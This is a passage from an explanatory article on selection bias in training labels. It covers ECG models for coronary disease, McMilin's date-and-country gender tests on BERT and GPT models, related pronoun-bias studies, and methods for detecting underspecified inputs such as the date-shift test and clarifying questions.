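Other heart diseases could have a similar effect. A patient with a failing heart valve may have an abnormal ECG and may need angiography before surgery, whatever the state of the coronary arteries. Like the kidney-stone patients in Berkson's hospital, such patients already have a reason to be in the sample, so coronary disease could be less common among them than among other tested patients. A model would then learn to give their ECGs low scores. This might explain why the broad model ranked some high-risk patients at the bottom. To check,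 researchers could also give the model the symptoms and blood test results that the doctors had, and see whether the misleading correlation disappears.

The difference between countries is a smaller worry. ST-MEM, ECGFounder and ECGFlow were fine-tuned and evaluated at the same American hospital and still did worse than chance on its untested patients, while the OMI model still worked when moved from China to the United States. Chinese and American doctors may nevertheless differ in how they choose patients for angiography and how they diagnose unstable angina. The study is also a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it or repeat it elsewhere.

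### Choosing a label that the input can reveal

Schubert and colleagues conclude that a label can be medically valid and still be a bad target for a particular model. Acute coronary syndrome is a sensible category for doctors, who have more than an ECG to go on, but OMI or STEMI may be a better target for a model that uses only the ECG.

Other ECG studies support this choice. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* (Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used the 540,372 Swedish ECGs mentioned above. Its model reached an AUC of at least 0.95 for OMI and at least 0.87 for other heart attacks. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model*, a study of 1,188 patients with chest pain, warns that an ECG alone isn't enough to diagnose unstable angina definitively.

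A model trained on the narrower label, occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), may give a low score to a patient with unstable angina, so a doctor who treats a low score as an all-clear could send a seriously ill person home. The score should be named for what it predicts, "risk of a blocked artery" rather than "risk of heart disease". To cover unstable angina as well, the model needs inputs that reveal it, such as symptoms and troponin tests. Developers also need data that record the subtypes separately, because a single yes-or-no label for acute coronary syndrome doesn't let them pick out the cases that the model's inputs can reveal.

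Gustafsson and colleagues handled selective labels differently, by counting every patient without a confirmed heart attack as a control, including those who had never been catheterised. This gives every patient a label, which is positive only if the patient has a heart attack and doctors found it. In the simulation, this would preserve the correct ranking, with 26% of all patients at x = 0 labelled positive, compared with 50% at x = 1. However, patients whose heart attacks were missed are labelled healthy in both training and testing. If doctors regularly overlook a certain kind of heart attack, the model will learn to miss it too, and its AUC won't reflect the error.

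Two of the models in Nercessian and colleagues' comparison predict MACE directly, which doesn't require a catheterisation result. But they predict whether a patient will have a cardiac event instead of whether the patient has a blocked artery, and a stent won't treat a risk that comes from another disease.

### Comparing rankings on both sides of the selection

The same kind of test works wherever the inputs for unselected cases are still available. The important step is to find an outcome recorded for both selected and unselected cases, whether or not they had the test that produces the training label. This could be death within 30 days for heart patients, or a cancer diagnosis in the following years for a model trained on biopsy results.

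The analyst should then score both groups with the model, without retraining it, and compare its AUC for that same outcome in each group. If the analyst uses the training label for one group and the new outcome for the other, any difference in AUC could come from either the patients or the outcome. Plotting how often the outcome occurs at each level of the score is also useful, because a U-shaped curve can produce an AUC of 0.5.

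A classifier can have a lower AUC among unselected patients even without selection bias, because these untested patients may be harder to rank, for instance if few of them have clear-cut disease. An AUC below 0.5, which means the ranking has reversed, is much harder to explain this way, because a model that only lacks information should fall towards 0.5 but not below it. If the ranking reverses for several outcomes, and a model trained on a visible component of the label doesn't reverse on the same patients, selection bias is a strong candidate explanation. The analyst still has to consider whether treatment or unrelated illness could have produced the pattern.

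Sometimes no suitable outcome exists. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. Applied to catheterisation, it would start with the patients of the doctors who test most readily. The model would remove those it rates least likely to be ill until it tests as few patients as a stricter doctor does. If more of the remaining patients are ill than of those the stricter doctor tested, the model has selected patients better. The method requires the doctors to see similar patients, and it can't evaluate the model on patients whom even the doctors who test most readily wouldn't test.

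## Testing language models on sentences that give no clue to gender

People who use a language model can rarely see its training data, let alone the texts that never got into it, whereas a hospital keeps the ECGs of patients it never tested. Users can still choose what to ask the model, and McMilin's pronoun test relies on this.

### The masked-gender test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write sentences that contain no cause of the label. McMilin's say only that someone was, is or will be at some stage of life, such as "a teenager" or "an adult". She left out old age because women outlive men in many places.
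2. Choose a circumstance W that is unrelated to the label in the target population but may have affected which cases entered the training data. Insert many values of W into each sentence.
3. Give the sentences to the model and read the probability it assigns to each label.
4. Average the probabilities over all sentences with the same value of W, then fit a straight line through the averages.

The line should be flat if the model treats W as irrelevant, and it should slope if selection linked W to gender, as in the causal diagram for the year and the pronoun. McMilin expected female words to become more likely as women's access improved, in later years and in countries with greater gender equality. A slope in the opposite direction would be evidence against her hypothesis.

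### BERT and RoBERTa

In the first of her two 2022 papers, McMilin tested the large versions of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Both models were trained to fill in blanks, so she could use them unchanged. For each blank, she took the model's five most likely words and added up the probabilities of the female words, such as "she" and "mother", and separately those of the male words.

The years ran from 1801 to 2011. The countries were the bottom ten and top ten in the World Economic Forum's 2021 gender equality ranking, from Afghanistan to Iceland. She also used the names of subreddits, which are topic-based Reddit forums, ordered by the share of commenters who said they were women.

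For comparison, she fine-tuned (further trained) smaller versions of the models to predict gendered words, using about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies for one set of models and about 320,000 Reddit posts for another. These models could answer only "male" or "female". She expected them to show roughly the strongest correlation that a model could learn from such sources.

| W | Model | Slope, female words | Slope, male words |
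|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Fine-tuned on biographies | 0.558 | −0.558 |
| Year | BERT | 0.235 | −0.016 |
| Year | RoBERTa | 0.149 | −0.055 |
| Country | Fine-tuned on biographies | 0.817 | −0.817 |
| Country | BERT | 0.381 | −0.589 |
| Country | RoBERTa | 0.277 | −0.247 |
| Subreddit | Fine-tuned on Reddit | 0.243 | −0.243 |
| Subreddit | BERT | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Subreddit | RoBERTa | 0.071 | −0.074 |

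The slopes give the change from one item on the list to the next, so they allow comparisons between models but not between years and countries. McMilin's plots use percentages, so BERT's slope of 0.381 means the probability of a female word rises by about 7 percentage points from the lowest-ranked country to the highest.

All the slopes for years and countries have the predicted sign. With years, BERT's slope for male words is almost zero, but its slope for female words is clearly positive. McMilin noticed that both models gave higher probabilities to both male and female words for years after 2000, which hides some of the shift from one to the other. The fine-tuned models don't have this problem because their two probabilities always add up to 100%.

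As she expected, models learned the strongest correlations with year and subreddit when each training text began with that information, but she didn't expect the model trained with each person's birthplace to have a smaller country slope (0.591) than the one trained without it (0.817).

### A comparison of training data

RoBERTa's training data included everything in BERT's, plus other sources such as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. McMilin therefore expected RoBERTa to associate subreddit names with gender and BERT not to. BERT's slopes were about a fifth to a tenth the size of RoBERTa's, and its male slope had the opposite sign.

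The difference between the two models probably comes from their training data. RoBERTa isn't more sensitive to irrelevant words in general, because BERT had the larger female slopes for both years and countries.

It is less clear that selection produced the correlation. The list includes "nfl", "leagueoflegends" and "relationships", and men and women may well differ in their interest in these topics. RoBERTa could have learned a real difference, while BERT may not have recognised a name like "pcmasterrace". In addition, OpenWebText contains the pages linked from Reddit, not the Reddit discussions, and McMilin only conjectures that subreddit names appear in it.

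McMilin copied the list unchanged to avoid picking names that suited her hypothesis, and called for more robust testing. In the second 2022 paper, she dropped the subreddits because she couldn't confidently identify gender-neutral ones.

### From BERT to GPT-4 Turbo

For the 2024 study, McMilin combined ten verb forms with six life stages to make 60 sentences for each of 30 dates and each of 20 countries, or 3,000 in total. In the conference paper, she tested models ranging from BERT-base to GPT-3.5. In a later version, she added GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo Preview, which she tested in February 2024.

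GPT-style models don't fill in blanks, so she put each sentence inside one of three prompts. One was an instruction to read a passage and fill in the missing gendered pronoun. The other two were unfinished statements, such as "The gendered pronoun missing in this sentence: '…', is". She chose all three before she had access to the GPT-4 models.

The BERT and GPT families generally showed similar correlations with both dates and countries. BERT and RoBERTa needed no prompt, so the prompts alone can't explain the result, though they may affect its size. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that when prompts contain instructions and mention gender, models favour "they" more and "he" less. All three of McMilin's prompts mention gender. Because she used the same prompts for every date, the prompts couldn't create a slope by themselves, but they could make one steeper or flatter.

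Model size made relatively little difference, even though the number of parameters varied by a factor of more than 1,000. This fits McMilin's explanation, since the sentences contain no clue for a bigger model to use. But BERT and GPT-3 also differ in their training data and design, so a comparison within one family is more informative. In the second 2022 paper, she compared the base and large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa and found no obvious trend with size either.

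Post-training appeared to matter more. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. McMilin suggests the relatively small datasets used at these stages may be responsible. The correlation was stronger in GPT-4 Turbo Preview than in GPT-4, so it didn't fade steadily as models improved.

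### Why some slopes are hard to compare

BART and UL2 generally had the smallest slopes. Both were trained on a mixture of tasks, such as restoring missing stretches of text of different lengths. McMilin speculates that this variety gave them more context during training, so fewer of their training tasks were unspecified. She also warns that the models differ in other ways, including their architecture and the size of their training data.

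Another problem is that McMilin's slopes use the raw probabilities of gendered pronouns, which were low overall in BART and UL2. Suppose the share of "she" among gendered pronouns rises from 30% to 60% in two models. If gendered pronouns have a total probability of 90% in the first model, the probability of "she" rises by 27 percentage points. If they have a total probability of only 10% in the second, it rises by 3 points. The second slope is a ninth as steep, although the correlation between year and gender is equally strong in both models.

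Anyone repeating the test should therefore also report the share of "she" among gendered pronouns. This share can still be unreliable if the model rarely uses a gendered pronoun, because McMilin's method records only the five most likely words at each position. If "she" rises from 3% to 4% and moves from sixth place to fifth, its recorded probability goes from 0% to 4%.

The length of the answer can matter too. GPT-style models could write up to 20 tokens, and if an answer contained several pronouns, McMilin added up their probabilities and divided by the answer's length. A wordier model would get lower figures. This could explain some of the apparent effect of post-training, which often changes how a model phrases its answers.

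### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the year and country test on models released in 2025 or 2026. McMilin tested models that were current between 2018 and early 2024, so the results don't measure how strong the correlation is in today's models.

Some related work suggests that irrelevant context still affects how models infer gender. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models on scenes that contained something people associate with one gender. When something associated with women was present but the person had nothing to do with it, the rate of female answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, this effect was 73% as large as when the person was directly involved. *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* reports that irrelevant features, such as the pronoun used for an unrelated person,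 became the best predictors of the models' answers.

These studies used gendered cues, and a year is not gendered, so models could have stopped responding to years while still responding to stereotypes. Only a test that varies the year can show whether they have.

The test takes more work if a provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, because the tester has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Distinguishing a 50% share of "she" in one year from 53% in another, with a difference of two standard errors, takes about 2,200 answers per year. *Guilt by Association* collected ten responses per prompt, which is enough to detect large effects if there are many prompts, but too few to reliably measure a small shift in a single sentence.

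### Sentences without gender-associated words

McMilin's sentences all follow much the same pattern. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, tested 28 models on a wider variety. They looked for words that occur equally readily near "he" and "she" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and gave each word w the score

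δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. A positive score means the word is associated with "she", and a negative score means it is associated with "he".

The researchers chose 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write sentences containing them. They then made a male and a female version of each sentence and removed any pair containing a word strongly associated with gender. They filtered the occupation sentences in Winogender and a similar set, WinoBias, in the same way. A model counted as having no preference on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other, which allows a split of up to about 62% to 38%.

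The models had no preference in only 9% to 41% of the shortest new sentences. The range was wider for the filtered occupation sentences, from about 3% to 44%. For "We appreciate that ___'s here," 22 of the 28 models preferred the male version. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender related language* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that most models also preferred the male version of "The flight cancellation affected ___" but that the preference reversed for "___ plans adventurous vacations every year."

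This fits McMilin's account in that models favour one gender even when the sentence gives them hardly any reason to. But it doesn't identify selection as the cause. The score also has a limitation that makes some preference likely even in a model that predicts the text perfectly. Writing out the two PMI terms gives

δ(w) = log [P(w | "she") / P(w | "he")]

so the score doesn't depend on how common the pronouns are. Suppose a corpus contains 2 million uses of "he" and 1 million of "she", and that a word occurs near 1% of each. Its score is zero, yet 20,000 of its neighbouring pronouns are "he" and only 10,000 are "she". A model that learned these frequencies would find "he" twice as likely and count as having a preference.

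If authors wrote more about men, selection could have produced this excess of "he" without linking gender to any word in the sentence. Similarly, a biographical record can contain 9% women in every year, so that gender is not correlated with year. Belem and colleagues measured an overall preference, which is not a correlation between input and label, while McMilin measured such a correlation by testing how the preference changes with W.

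But an excess of "he" can't explain all of the preferences. On the shortest sentences, MPT 30B preferred the female version more often than the male one by 58 percentage points, while Mixtral preferred the male version more often by 52 points. All the models favoured "he" on the filtered occupation sentences.

The Pythia models, which vary in size, gave different results even though they were all trained on the same text, the Pile. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed no gender preference in 12% of the shortest sentences, compared with 31% for the 12-billion-parameter model, and there was no consistent trend with size. If selection in the training data were the main cause, these models should have agreed more closely. The differences look more like the result of an underspecified training pipeline.

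Belem and colleagues looked for hidden associations in the sentences and tried grouping them, but found no obvious pattern. They suggest that the cause may not be a simple effect of the training data. Combinations of words could still be the cause, since the researchers scored each word separately. For example, "adventurous" and "vacations" could each be neutral while the phrase "adventurous vacations" is not.

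### Right about text, wrong about people

A language model learns to predict text, so its association between year and gender may be correct for that text. If most articles about people born in 1853 are about men, a model that predicts "he" in such an article will usually be right. McMilin accepts that the correlations may be predictive for Wikipedia entries or Reddit commenters, but writes that they won't necessarily hold for men and women in general.

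Whether the correlation is an error therefore depends on the target population. An editor who uses the model to complete encyclopaedia entries wants it to reflect who gets an entry. Someone translating family letters from Finnish doesn't, because about half of the teenagers in those families were girls. Many uses fall in between. Historians, for instance, mostly ask about people who left records, who are also a selected group but were selected differently from the people on Wikipedia.

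The sentence "In 1853, ___ was a teenager" doesn't indicate which population the user means. McMilin points out that a user can exploit this by adding a date to make the pronoun they prefer more likely.

### How neutral are years and countries?

McMilin assumes that W is unrelated to gender in the target population. This is a good approximation for birth years, although wars have left some countries with many more adult women than men. It is less accurate for countries. Saudi Arabia, which is on her list, has many more male than female residents because of its migrant workforce, so a model that favours "he" for adults living there isn't necessarily wrong.

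Another difficulty is that the countries come from the two ends of a ranking, with none from the middle, so the fitted line mostly compares two groups. Most of the top ten are wealthy, unlike most of the bottom ten, and the groups also differ in region and probably in the kind of English text that people write about them. Any of these differences could produce a slope. Adding countries from the middle would show whether the share of "she" rises gradually with equality or only differs between the two groups.

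The changing use of "he" could explain the slope for years, and differences in wealth could explain the slope for countries, but neither could explain both. Selection predicts both slopes with one mechanism, which makes it more plausible, though two separate causes could also have produced them.

The choice of sentences could also affect the results. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) found that the models tested tended to favour "he", "him" or "his" when a sentence about an occupation gave no context. The researchers warn that such results may be due to the choice of occupations or the sentence templates. McMilin's 60 sentences per date are variations on one template, so they aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence. The narrow bands around her fitted lines don't show what would happen with a different kind of sentence.

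Models also respond to irrelevant context for reasons other than selection. In another of Gautam and colleagues' tests, an opening sentence established a person's pronoun, and the model had to use it again later. The input gave the answer, and people got almost every case right. Adding one sentence about someone else with a different pronoun lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Selection can't change the right answer to such a question, so the models must have failed to use the information in the input. Sensitivity to an irrelevant word is therefore not enough to show selection. A slope in McMilin's test is stronger evidence than this kind of distraction because she predicted its direction.

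### Training without the selection

The most direct test would be to train the same model on data with and without the suspected selection, then compare the slopes. McMilin didn't do this, and nobody else appears to have.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) fine-tuned models on fiction from separate decades between 1950 and 2019, using 593 books in total, and compared the models' biases. Each decade's fiction reflects who got published and whom authors chose to write about, so a difference between decades could come from that selection, or from changing attitudes or language.

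Wikipedia biographies would be a better starting point, because they usually give birth year and gender. A researcher could count the men and women in each decade and use the odds rule to calculate how often a model should predict "she" if it learned only from those frequencies. The researcher could then train one model on the original biographies and another on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every decade. If selection caused the slope, the first model should match the calculation and the second should show no slope.

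The researcher would have to train both models from scratch. A model such as BERT has already learned from Wikipedia before any fine-tuning, so a slope that remained in the balanced version could be left over from that earlier training.

### Dropping sentences that the model gets wrong

Testers sometimes keep only the items that a model handles well, for example to make sure that it understands the question. This selection can itself bias the result.

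*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measures the effect in a different kind of test. Many models write out their reasoning before answering. To test whether the answer depends on the written steps, researchers can change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Some studies report the result only for questions the model originally answered correctly.

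Pan and Pan gave the model GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, of which it solved 51.5%. When they changed an intermediate value, it gave the right new answer in 50.7% of all cases, but in 58.1% of the cases where it had solved the original problem. Keeping only the solved problems raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. Three other models also scored higher after this filtering, but the increase was statistically significant on its own for only one of them.

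They show that the size of the bias is always

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here A is the quantity being measured, and C is 1 for items that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. The filter is harmless only if A and C are uncorrelated.

The formula also applies to McMilin's test. Suppose a tester has 200 sentences and keeps only those for which the model gets the pronoun right after the tester adds "male" or "female". Half the sentences are simple. The model passes 90% of these, and changing the year shifts its probability of "she" by 4 percentage points. The other half are complicated. The model passes 30% of these, and changing the year shifts the probability by 16 points. The average shift over all 200 sentences is 10 points. The filter keeps 90 simple and 30 complicated sentences, whose average shift is 7 points, so the model looks less biased than it is.

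In this example, the complexity of a sentence is a common cause of passing the filter and of the shift. A filter can also act as a collider. A model may solve a problem by reasoning or by using a shortcut, so the two can become correlated among solved problems, like the two diseases in Berkson's hospital. Pan and Pan describe this possibility but detected no shortcut use in their main tests, so they don't attribute the measured bias to it. The number of steps they could change in a problem accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

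McMilin used a mild version of such a filter when choosing prompts. She looked for prompts that made models give gendered pronouns a high probability, and checked them on several dates. This could favour prompts that suit some models better than others, but she didn't choose them for their slopes.

Belem and colleagues used a stronger filter, dropping a pair of sentences if ChatGPT judged either version unnatural. Other models would probably also have strongly preferred one version in many of those pairs. Removing them may have made the models look more even-handed, so the true share of sentences without a preference may be even lower.

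Pan and Pan advise including every item for which the tester can measure the outcome. In the pronoun test, this means keeping sentences even if the model answers "they" or gives "he" and "she" a low probability. If some answers are unusable, the tester should report how many for each year. Dropping sentences could create a slope if, for example, a model tends to answer "they" instead of "she" in sentences about recent years.

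## Detecting unspecified inputs while a model is in use

When a translation tool encounters the gender-neutral Finnish pronoun "hän", offering both "he" and "she" is often better than guessing. But if the text identifies the person as somebody's aunt, only "she" makes sense. The tool therefore has to distinguish unspecified inputs from well-specified ones as they arrive. McMilin's method for this uses the correlation between dates and pronouns as a signal.

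### Changing the date

The tester makes two copies of a sentence, one starting with an early date such as "In 1901" and the other with a late date such as "In 2016". The tester runs the model on both and takes the absolute difference between the two probabilities of a female pronoun. If the difference is above 0.5 percentage points, the sentence counts as unspecified.

Suppose "she" gets 30% of the probability assigned to gendered pronouns with the early date and 42% with the late one. The score is 12, so the sentence counts as unspecified. If "she" instead rises from 99.2% to 99.3%, the score is 0.1 and the sentence counts as well-specified.

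Once another word in a sentence has settled a pronoun's gender, the date adds no information about it. If changing the date still changes the model's answer, the model has probably found nothing in the sentence that settles the gender. This method works only if the model has learned the correlation between date and gender, because otherwise the date won't affect its answers on unspecified sentences either. The model must also be able to use the evidence in a sentence, or the date may affect its answers on well-specified sentences too.

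A stereotype can make a model confident without evidence, so the simpler check of whether it divides its probability fairly evenly between "he" and "she" can miss unspecified gender. In a sentence about an engineer of unknown gender, a model might give "he" 93% with an early date and 90% with a late one. Both probabilities are high, but the date test gives a score of 3 and flags the sentence. An early abstract on the method, *Exploiting Selection Bias on Underspecified Tasks in Large Language Models*, called the score an "uncertainty metric", which is a little misleading because the model can be confident about a sentence that the score flags.

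### Scores for the doctor sentences

McMilin gives the scores of six models on the eight sentences about a doctor. GPT-3.5 SFT had supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3.5 RLHF is a later version that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the vaccination sentences with "the man" and "the woman" are well-specified.

| Ending | Listener | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3.5 SFT | GPT-3.5 RLHF |
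|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation | the man | 1.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Vacation | the woman | 4.3 | 27.3 | 4.0 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 16.6 |
| Vacation | someone | 10.6 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Vacation | the patient | 1.9 | 6.6 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Vaccination | the man | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Vaccination | the woman | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
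| Vaccination | someone | 11.3 | 10.5 | 41.3 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Vaccination | the patient | 6.1 | 12.3 | 19.2 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 26.7 |

The threshold of 0.5 classifies 46 of the 48 scores correctly. RoBERTa-base produces a false alarm, scoring 0.7 on the well-specified vaccination sentence with "the woman". GPT-3.5 RLHF scores 0.0 on the vacation sentence with "the man", which is a miss because nothing in that sentence reveals the doctor's gender.

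A threshold of 1 would have avoided the false alarm without causing new errors, but no threshold could have avoided the miss, because GPT-3.5 RLHF also scores 0.0 on both well-specified sentences.

A plausible explanation for the miss is that two cues made "he" so probable that the date made no visible difference. Wrongly taking the pronoun to refer to the man favours "he", and so does assuming that doctors are men. When the listener is a woman, these cues conflict, and the same model scores 16.6. Five of the six models score lower for "the man" than for "the woman" in the vacation sentences, which fits this explanation.

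### Results on the two test sets

The doctor sentences come from McMilin's extended version of Winogender. Its 480 sentences cover 60 occupations, each with two endings and four possible listeners. McMilin added the listeners "the man" and "the woman", which make the task well-specified in the 120 sentences where the pronoun refers to them. In another 120, they reveal the listener's gender, but the pronoun refers to the other person.

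Working out whom these pronouns refer to is hard for some models, so McMilin also made a simplified set with only one person per sentence. She removed the listener and put "female", "male" or nothing before the occupation, as in the sentence about the female engineer. She could do this easily for 48 of the occupations, which gave 144 sentences, 96 of them well-specified.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unspecified sentences that the method flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of well-specified sentences that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. It is more informative than ordinary accuracy here because flagging every sentence in the extended set would give an ordinary accuracy of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.50.

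| Model | TPR, extended | TPR, simplified | TNR, extended | TNR, simplified | Balanced accuracy, extended | Balanced accuracy, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 SFT | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 RLHF | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

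The paper's introduction reports that four models reached a balanced accuracy of at least 84% on one test set or the other. Only GPT-3.5 SFT reached that level on both. McMilin tested 14 models on the two sets, and 5 of the 28 results were that high. A developer therefore can't assume that the method will work on a new model, and should first try it on sentences whose classification is known.

RoBERTa-large did much worse on the supposedly easier set because it produced many more false alarms. The date changed its answer by more than half a percentage point in 61% of the sentences that say "male" or "female". The same thing happened with BERT and the smaller RoBERTa. McMilin says that explaining this needs further investigation. These models may connect "woman" with "she" more firmly than they connect "female engineer" with "she", because the occupation makes "he" more likely. The low threshold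 adds to the false alarms. If changing the date moves a model from 97% "she" to 98%, the model has clearly used the word "female", but the method still flags the sentence.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unspecified inputs are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sentences are unspecified. With GPT-3.5 SFT's rates on the extended set, the method would flag 74 of them and 45 well-specified ones, so about 62% of its flags would be correct. With RoBERTa-large's rates on the simplified set, it would flag 75 unspecified sentences and about 550 well-specified ones, so only 12% would be correct. A tool that acted on those flags would often offer "he or she" for people whose gender the text had already given.

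### When the date has no effect

With GPT-4, the method produced no false alarms on either set, but it flagged only 24% of the unspecified sentences in the extended set. In the example with 1,000 sentences, every flag would be correct, but 76 of the 976 unflagged sentences would be unspecified. An unflagged sentence would therefore have an 8% chance of being unspecified, compared with 10% before the test, so the user would learn almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

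McMilin found that detection works better in models with a stronger date correlation. GPT-4 Turbo Preview, for example, has a stronger correlation than GPT-4 and a better detection rate. The method therefore depends on a flaw in the model, and removing that flaw would also disable the detector, even though the model might still guess. If it assigned "he" a 90% probability for a doctor in every year, the date test would score the sentence zero and classify it as well-specified.

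A model can also have the date correlation but show no visible effect. Suppose moving from the early date to the late one multiplies the odds of "she" by 1.5. If "she" starts at 50%, it rises to 60% and the method flags the sentence. If it starts at 1%, it rises to just under 1.5%, so the score is slightly below the threshold.

This probably explains why the method missed unspecified sentences more often for the occupations with the smallest and largest shares of women, as McMilin reported in an earlier version of the paper. She suggested that for these occupations, the association between gender and occupation overwhelms the effect of the date. These are also the sentences in which a model is most likely to infer gender from a stereotype.

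Comparing odds instead of probabilities would make such shifts easier to see, but it would also magnify meaningless ones. An increase in the probability of "she" from 0.01% to 0.02% doubles the odds, even in a sentence that identifies the person as a man.

Some of the misses may be fixable. McMilin chose the 0.5 threshold for convenience and didn't tune it or the prompts for each model. Since GPT-4 had no false alarms, a lower threshold might have caught more of the unspecified sentences. Anyone who tunes the threshold should measure its accuracy on different sentences.

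McMilin also conjectures that later GPT models did worse because their training data included Winogender, a public benchmark. Winogender pairs the same sentences with different pronouns, so a model that had memorised them would be less likely to follow the date. But this can't easily explain the whole drop, because GPT-4's date correlation was also weaker than GPT-4 Turbo Preview's on the sentences about teenagers and adults, which don't come from Winogender. New sentences about the same occupations would test the conjecture better. The simplified set comes close, but its sentences are also easier to understand, so a better score there could be due to either their novelty or their simplicity.

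### Access to token probabilities

The method needs the model's probabilities for at least the five most likely tokens at each position. Some providers have withheld them, and McMilin could test the GPT-4 models only after OpenAI made them available. The alternative is again to count the pronouns in repeated answers. If "she" has a probability near 50%, detecting a difference of half a percentage point at two standard errors takes about 80,000 answers for each date. A 15-point difference takes about 90, so counting can find large effects but can't reproduce the original threshold.

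With access to the probabilities, the test takes only two runs per sentence and no extra training. McMilin's code repository, *Reproducing Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, includes the scripts and links to online demos, one of which lets users look for correlations in tasks that don't involve pronouns.

Adapting the detector to another label takes more thought. To detect that a text doesn't reveal someone's nationality, for example, a developer would first have to find an irrelevant detail that shifts the model's guesses about nationality. McMilin acknowledges that this requires expertise in the subject and a hypothesis about how the training data came about.

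### Asking the model whether something is missing

Methods based on clarifying questions don't need a known spurious correlation. The simplest is to ask the model whether the request is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) did this with ten models and 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

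Most of the models recognised many of the ambiguous questions, often 60–80%, but also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 again made the opposite mistake, correctly classifying roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

The models rarely acted on the ambiguity they could recognise, and almost always answered directly when Su and Cardie simply gave them the questions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages improved the answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie suggest that training teaches models not to mention ambiguity because it rewards answers that people find useful. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4.1 generation, so current ones may ask more often.

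Recognising an ambiguous question may also be easier than noticing missing information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas a request that lacks information about the case may contain no sign that anything is missing. For example, the meaning of "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" is clear, and so is the model's task, but the sentence doesn't give the person's gender. A model that checks for double meanings could reasonably classify it as unambiguous.

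Asking about the specific gap therefore seems better, for example "Does the text say whether the doctor is a man or a woman?" Developers can do this if they know which information is likely to be missing, as in translation from Finnish. The model still has to work out whom the pronoun refers to, so developers should test the question on sentences like Winogender's before relying on it.

Another approach is to have a model answer the same request several times and compare the answers. If they differ, the request may be unspecified. But this fails in the same way as checking the model's confidence. If a sentence never mentions a doctor's gender but the model gives "he" a probability of 99%, ten answers will all be "he" about 90% of the time.

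### Responding to a gap

Developers can also instruct a model to decide whether to answer or ask a clarifying question. The prompt in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of clarification over several turns, makes the model start every reply with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". Other software can then easily read the decision, but the format doesn't ensure that the decision is correct.

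Asking the user to clarify isn't always the best response. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that clarifying questions take extra turns, while answers that cover every reading tend to be long and hard for other programs to process. Covering both readings takes only a few words when a pronoun is missing, but it could double the work for a research report that takes an hour to write.

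A model can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, counts this separately from asking a question and from showing no awareness that information is missing. In a translation, a short note that the original doesn't give the person's gender would let the reader correct a wrong guess.

The methods need different things and miss different cases:

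| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the date | Token probabilities and a model with a known date correlation | Gaps that the model fills with near certainty, or in the same way for every date |
| Asking whether the request is ambiguous | One extra query | Missing information that leaves no competing readings |
| Comparing several answers | Repeated queries | Guesses that the model makes every time |
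| Waiting for the model to ask | Nothing extra | About 95% or more of ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test |

For a tool that handles one known kind of gap, asking the model a specific question is probably the best place to start, because it works without token probabilities and doesn't depend on a flaw that the next version may lack. The date test is more useful for checking the answers. If the model's answer is that the text reveals the doctor's gender, but changing the year shifts its pronoun predictions by 15 percentage points, a person should read the sentence.

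## Correcting the bias, and when the data do not allow it

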